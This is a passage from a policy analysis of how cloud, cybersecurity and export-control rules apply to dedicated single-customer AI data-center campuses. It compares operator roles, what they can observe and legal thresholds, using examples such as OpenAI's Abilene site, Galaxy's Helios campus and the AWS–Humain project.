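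The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" makes the rule depend on what customers do with the chips as well as who they are. These systems choose which products or videos to show people, and BIS considers them less dangerous. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent chips above the threshold without a license to recommend shoes, but would need a license to train a general AI model. An operator relying on the exemption would need evidence of what the customer was doing, which ownership records and measurements of how busy the chips were would not provide.

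Physical shipments remain under stricter control in some respects. Sending even a small number of advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad can require a license, while renting the company the same number remotely falls below the licensing threshold. The rule also requires a license for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies using this exemption must file monthly reports.

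This exemption is hard to apply to single-customer racks. If AWS put advanced AI chips in an Outposts rack for a bank in Singapore, AWS would own and operate the rack, but the bank would house and use it. AWS could argue that the chips were destined for an American company, and BIS could reply that the bank was the real user. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", which may be different companies when a provider installs its equipment in a customer's building.

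The rule mainly concerns data centers outside the United States. A Chinese company that rented machines in Texas would not normally trigger it, because the chips would not have left the United States. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, instructed the Commerce Department to propose customer verification rules for US companies that rent computing infrastructure to foreigners. The order's definition of this infrastructure expressly includes "dedicated" products, which give one person all the computing resources of a physical machine.

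### What triggers each law

Having only one customer does not by itself exempt an operator from any of these laws, though it can affect which duties apply. Who owns or runs the site often has a larger effect on those duties.

| Law | What triggers it | Does exclusivity change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, cloud services | An elastic pool that users can share; a provider above the size limit that is active in the EU | No, private cloud counts |
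| NIS2, data center services | Housing and running IT equipment for others; the same size and location conditions | No, unless the user also owns and operates the site |
| Data Act | Supplying a shared pool of computing to a customer in the EU | Not by itself; custom-built services have fewer duties |
| DORA | A financial firm's reliance on a technology supplier | Not for contract duties, but it makes direct oversight less likely |
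| UK bill | A data center of at least 1 megawatt providing services in the UK | Only if the site serves its owner, which raises the threshold to 10 megawatts |
| US controls on shipping chips | The type of chip, its destination, and the identity of the recipient and its parent company | No |
| US rule on remote access | More than 12 million TPP for companies with headquarters or parents in listed countries, from data centers abroad | No, though separate sites may affect how providers count the total |
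| Executive Order 13984 | Renting computing infrastructure to foreign customers | No, dedicated machines count |

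## What the precedents imply for dedicated AI campuses

None of these laws exempts a company for having only one customer, but several give cloud providers, landlords and owners different duties. To apply them to an AI campus, a regulator would need to know what each company does there, and public announcements often leave that out. For example, DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* describes the companies' first deal, from August 2026, as a "compute agreement", which could mean anything from rented servers to a full cloud service.

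### Three ways to supply a campus

A supplier does least when it leases out a building with power and cooling. Galaxy Digital is developing a campus called Helios in Texas. According to Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026), Galaxy's filings show 526 megawatts of computing equipment there for CoreWeave, in three phases. CoreWeave is itself a cloud provider that rents AI chips to other companies, so the machines may serve many customers even though Galaxy has one large tenant.

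A supplier does more when it rents out a managed cluster of bare machines. It owns, connects and repairs the servers. The customer gets whole servers rather than virtual machines and chooses all the software on them, including the operating system. Oracle sells large AI clusters this way. In 2024 ITOps Times described Oracle's Supercluster as a network of "bare metal" servers with up to 131,072 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

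OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, probably fits this description, although the contract is not public. Crusoe, a data center developer, built it. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses there but does not run the facility, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates that the last two of the eight buildings began operating around November 1, 2026. That brought the campus to 824 megawatts of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

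AWS AI Factories are full cloud services. The customer provides a building and power it has already secured, and AWS installs and manages the equipment (AWS, 2025). Customers can train and run their own models there with the same technology that AWS offers in its public regions. One company can divide the site into separate accounts for its business units, or several organizations can share it as a "trusted multi-tenant community".

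The largest example announced so far is in Saudi Arabia, where Amazon plans to install up to 150,000 AI chips in a data center built by Humain, a Saudi AI company. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the site will serve local and global demand for AI computing, according to Gulf Construction's *AWS, HUMAIN to set up unique Saudi AI zone*. If Humain sells that computing to others, Amazon will have one customer at a site with many users, much as Oracle does with an Alloy operator.

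The three examples answer the five questions about dedicated computing as follows. Some of the answers are inferences from the companies' usual roles.

| Question | Helios | Abilene | AI site planned with Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware? | Probably CoreWeave | Oracle | Probably AWS |
| Who holds the site? | Galaxy | Probably Crusoe | Humain |
| Who operates the control plane? | CoreWeave | Oracle for the servers, probably OpenAI for the jobs on them | AWS |
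| Who else may use the machines? | Any customer CoreWeave accepts | Probably nobody, apart from people who use OpenAI's models | Humain's customers, if it resells computing |
| Whose law reaches the operator? | US law | US law | Saudi law at the site, US law for AWS and its chips |

The name "AI factory" covers more than one arrangement. The analyst Steven Dickens says in TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* that Dell, Lenovo and HPE have been working on AI factories for customers' own buildings for two years. Those companies mainly sell equipment, so a customer that bought an AI factory from one of them and ran it with its own staff would have no outside cloud provider.

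Knowing who owns the hardware doesn't show which arrangement a campus uses either. Amazon built Project Rainier for Anthropic, and its main site is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI puts the site at 1,037 megawatts, the second-largest AI data center it knows of. Amazon owns the hardware there, but it could be running its standard cloud on it or giving Anthropic bare machines.

Even the boundary of a single-customer campus can be unclear. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but changed its mind, and Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe for the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. The US rule on remote access links data centers by how their networks share work, so it can combine sites that are far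 apart. A regulator that counted customers by site would have to choose between definitions like these, and the choice could determine whether it counted one customer or two for Crusoe.

### The argument from precedent

The earlier products suggest an argument for treating some campus operators as cloud providers:

1. Products such as Outposts and dedicated regions remained cloud services when only one customer could use them.
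2. They did so because the provider kept operating the system.
3. Some companies that supply AI campuses also keep operating the system.
4. Those companies should therefore have a cloud provider's duties.

The precedents are good evidence that a cloud reserved for one customer still counted as a cloud. NIST's definition includes private clouds, NIS2 covers them, and the CIA bought one as a copy of a public cloud. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the buyers and sellers had no reason to argue over the label. FedRAMP exempts some single-agency systems but still calls them private clouds, so the exemption is not a counterexample.

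The explanation in the second premise needs correcting, because a company can run a private cloud for itself. Who operates the system determines who the provider is, not whether the system is a cloud.

A rival explanation is that these products counted as cloud services because they were standard. The CIA wanted a copy of a cloud that already had many customers, and DISA asks whether the provider or the customer dictates the technology. A supplier that runs a campus built to the AI developer's own design would be a cloud provider if operation is what matters, but closer to a contractor if standardization is.

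The EU Data Act's relief for custom-built services mostly concerns switching to a competitor, so it supports standardization as a test for other duties less than it seems to. An unusual network or cooling system does not make it harder to keep logs or suspend an account, so for duties like these, who operates the campus is a better test than whether its design is standard.

Not every company that provides a dedicated AI campus goes on to operate the computing system. AWS says it manages the infrastructure in its AI Factories. Galaxy does not seem to operate the system on its campus, but its tenant CoreWeave does.

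Abilene is in between. A large cluster of bare machines can have two control planes, one that assigns servers to customers and another that assigns jobs to servers. Oracle would normally run the first, and OpenAI could run the second itself. Once Oracle has handed over every server on the campus, its control plane has little left to do. Oracle could probably still cut OpenAI off, but it would know much less about individual jobs than a provider that started each one.

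Being a cloud provider is not enough reason to require an operator to investigate its customer. Most of the duties in the precedents protect the customer or its data, with the main exceptions being the entry check for AWS's GovCloud and the US export rules. The precedents can therefore help a regulator decide which company should have a duty, but the regulator has to justify the duty on other grounds.

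### The case for provider duties

In 2023, when Chinese companies could still rent the AI chips they could not import, Egan and Heim argued against a complete ban on renting, because a provider can cut off a remote user. They thought the United States would do better to keep these customers on American clouds and monitor them.

This reasoning applies well when the provider runs the campus in its own building, less well when the chips are in the customer's building, and hardly at all when a landlord's tenant owns the chips.

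Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold near the computation used to train models like OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so only a handful of projects would have met the threshold. Providers would identify the customer's owners and directors, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into any companies the customer sublet it to. They would then watch for changes, such as a customer that seemed to be doing different work from what it had announced.

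The model for these checks was banking, where the record is mixed. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Some customers responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Checks on a few AI developers would cost far less. But an operator that depends on one developer for its income would have at least as much reason as those banks to ignore the rule until somebody enforced it.

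President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to declare the location and power of their large computing clusters. It also called for computing providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed extending this identification and reporting to domestic customers who used enough computing power. Providers would check what these customers reported about their work and stop the work if the customers broke the rules. Because providers would then be doing part of a regulator's job, the government would inspect them and might also license them.

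US policy since then has concentrated on foreign access. In its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS warned companies about supplying cloud infrastructure "or other computing products or services" to help certain foreign companies train advanced models. That wording was broad enough to cover a supplier that denied being a cloud provider. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the category of controlled AI models on which the warning depended, as Morrison Foerster explains.

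In January 2026 BIS set conditions for certain licenses to export advanced chips. The company that receives the chips must check its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorized remote access, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, recipients that rent out infrastructure face further conditions. For example, they may not transfer the weights (learned parameters) of a model trained on the chips to users the license does not name, unless BIS authorizes it.

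This design is useful for single-customer sites. Every recipient has the basic duty, so no company can escape it by not calling its site a "cloud", and only companies that rent out computing have additional duties.

The November 2026 rule on remote access could still change, and companies can comment on it until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the rule's computing threshold and on how BIS adds up the capacity of linked sites.

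Those who proposed wider duties recognize weaknesses in their proposals. If one country acts alone, developers and providers may move to countries with fewer rules. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same results with less computation. Egan and Heim also assumed that most AI developers would find it impractical to run their own data centers.

It is still partly right to assume that AI developers rent their computing hardware from other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. But the largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, which develops its own models. Meta owns the fourth largest. A duty that covered only companies supplying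 outsiders would miss a developer that ran such a site for itself, and it would give other developers a reason to do the same.

### What an operator can see without looking inside

AWS and Oracle designed their earlier products to keep their own staff out of customers' work. Customer verification conflicts with that design less than it might seem. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can estimate how much computation a customer used, and whether the work was training or everyday use of a finished model, without seeing any code or data.

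Different kinds of computing work produce different patterns of chip use and network traffic. A large training run typically keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already measure chip use and traffic to keep their services running well.

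A provider cannot tell from these traces what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. With further development, confidential computing might let customers prove such things without revealing the rest of their work.

Applying the categories that Heim and colleagues use to the three campus arrangements gives roughly the following picture.

| Information | Landlord | Operator of bare machines | Full cloud provider |
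|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which machines the customer has, and for how long | Only the space and power it leases | Yes | Yes, often for each account |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Power only | Yes | Yes |
| How hard each chip is working | No | Perhaps, with suitable monitoring tools | Usually possible |
| Code and data | No | No | No, unless the customer cooperates |

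A landlord can observe the least about a tenant's computing, though power readings reveal more than one might expect. In one experiment, software used measurements from individual servers to identify, with 95 percent accuracy, which of ten AI model designs a job involved. Heim and colleagues report similar accuracy in studies of other high-performance computing, including some that used only power readings.

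These results may not carry over to a campus. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody tried to disguise what was running. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A landlord's meter would also give a much cruder reading, because it may cover a whole building where many jobs run at once.

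A landlord can estimate an upper limit on its tenant's computing power from the electrical capacity it supplies. If CoreWeave filled its 526 megawatts at Helios with the same mix of chips as Abilene, it would have the computing power of about 650,000 H100s. It would be reasonable to require a landlord to identify its tenant and report how much electrical power the tenant can use, but not to certify what the tenant did with it, because the landlord has no good way of knowing.

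Billing records are also less informative when there is only one customer. Egan and Heim pointed out that providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can easily calculate a customer's total computation. If OpenAI pays for the whole of Abilene regardless of how much it uses, the bill need not include its usage. Oracle may still monitor the equipment, but it has less commercial reason to keep a detailed record of use.

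The total would not help much anyway. Executive Order 14110 set its main reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations used in training. At the peak speed Epoch AI estimates, Abilene could perform that many in about 14 hours, or in less than two days at a third of that speed. Few customers of an ordinary cloud exceed the threshold, so the total helps identify which ones are worth examining. The total on a campus is always above it, so a regulator would need to know whether the developer had used the machines for one huge training run, for hundreds of small experiments or to answer users' questions. A provider would need measurements from the network and the servers to tell these uses apart.

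A customer could try to disguise its work by changing how its software behaves, but Heim and colleagues expect this to slow the work. On a campus that costs billions of dollars, even a small slowdown is expensive. That expense would probably deter a developer that only wanted to avoid paperwork, but it might not deter one determined to hide a dangerous project.

### When everyone knows the customer

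An identity check is close to worthless when the customer is a well-known developer that uses its own site. Oracle already knows who OpenAI is, and the government can find the campus without Oracle's help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers estimate a site's capacity by combining satellite images of its cooling equipment with permits and hardware specifications.

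The check is more useful when the customer may pass computing on to others. AWS knows Humain well, but Humain could rent part of the Saudi site to companies that AWS has never dealt with. The US rule on remote access sets a threshold for Chinese companies that corresponds to about 300 chips of the kind in Abilene's first building, which would be about 0.2 percent of the 150,000 chips planned for the Saudi site. AWS would need information about Humain's customers, or separate accounts for them, to notice such a small share.

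A customer that wants an AI Factory first discusses its requirements with AWS staff, who then help assess and prepare the building. This gives AWS a good opportunity to settle who may use the site, and what Humain has to report about its customers, before installing any chips.

A provider can also have useful duties that do not involve finding out who the customer is. It can help protect models from theft, preserve records for an investigation after an accident, and stop a job if a regulator or court orders it to. These are arguably the strongest reasons for giving duties to the operator of a single-customer campus. They depend on the operator's control over the machines, and they are just as relevant when everyone knows who the customer is.

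Dedicated campuses make it harder to rely on the provider as an independent check on the developer. Heim and colleagues warn that when a provider and a developer are close partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They cite the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic as examples of such close ties. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and possibly rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

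The operator of a campus with one customer can have the same incentive without shared ownership, because it could lose all its income from the site if a report led a regulator to stop the developer's work.

This suggests that a regulator should not leave it to the operator to decide what is suspicious. It could require automatic logs in a fixed format, have inspectors compare them with the developer's reports, and penalize the operator for missing or altered records. There are few campuses of this size, so inspecting them would be much easier than inspecting every cloud customer. The developer would remain responsible for its models. Heim and colleagues likewise meant provider duties to complement the regulation of developers, not replace it.

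### Three racks and one gigawatt

The precedents come from installations much smaller than dedicated AI campuses. Oracle's smallest dedicated region has three racks. If each drew 13 kilowatts, like the first-generation Outposts racks with the highest power draw, together they would draw about 39 kilowatts.

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's first building has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about 2 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. At that rate, a campus with 1 gigawatt of IT power would have about 485,000 chips. Three ordinary racks would have enough power for at most 19 of these chips, and might contain no AI chips at all.

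In the extreme case, all three racks would be filled with AI chips. Three of Nvidia's standard GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, would hold 216 chips and draw about 445 kilowatts. Few buildings that can house an ordinary dedicated region could power and cool them.

| | Three ordinary racks | Three racks full of AI chips | One-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 39 kilowatts | 445 kilowatts | 1 gigawatt |
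| AI chips | 19 at most | 216 | About 485,000 |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations at peak speed | 33 years | 3 years | 11 hours |
| EU energy reporting, from 500 kilowatts | Below | Slightly below | 2,000 times the threshold |
| UK bill, from 1 megawatt | Below | Below | 1,000 times the threshold |
| US rule on remote access, above 12 million TPP | 6 percent of the threshold | 72 percent of the threshold | About 1,600 times the threshold |

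All three legal thresholds separate the campus from the three racks, but none was designed to identify powerful AI models. The EU's 500-kilowatt threshold, which Heim and colleagues mention, is for energy performance reporting. The UK bill is meant to keep data centers secure and running. The American threshold is closer to that purpose, but it counts only computing for companies with headquarters or parent companies in the listed countries.

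Each threshold is also a single cutoff, with no higher tiers for larger sites. A 20-megawatt data center for a bank and a 1-gigawatt campus for an AI developer fall on the same side of the British threshold, although the campus is 50 times larger. Other laws, such as NIS2 and the Data Act, have no threshold based on site size.

A very large Oracle region, with 450 racks drawing 13 kilowatts each, would need about 6 megawatts, enough to exceed the EU's energy threshold and the UK's general one. That is still less than 1 percent of the campus's power, so even the largest dedicated region is a better precedent for how the parties divide responsibilities than for how much is at stake.

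The difference in scale is a reason to give campus operators stronger duties, since a few days' use of a campus could produce a model that three racks could not produce in decades. But scale alone does not trigger such duties in the United States. A 1-gigawatt campus in Texas that serves an American developer would cross none of the three thresholds, because it is outside the EU and the UK, and the US rule on remote access would not normally apply to it.
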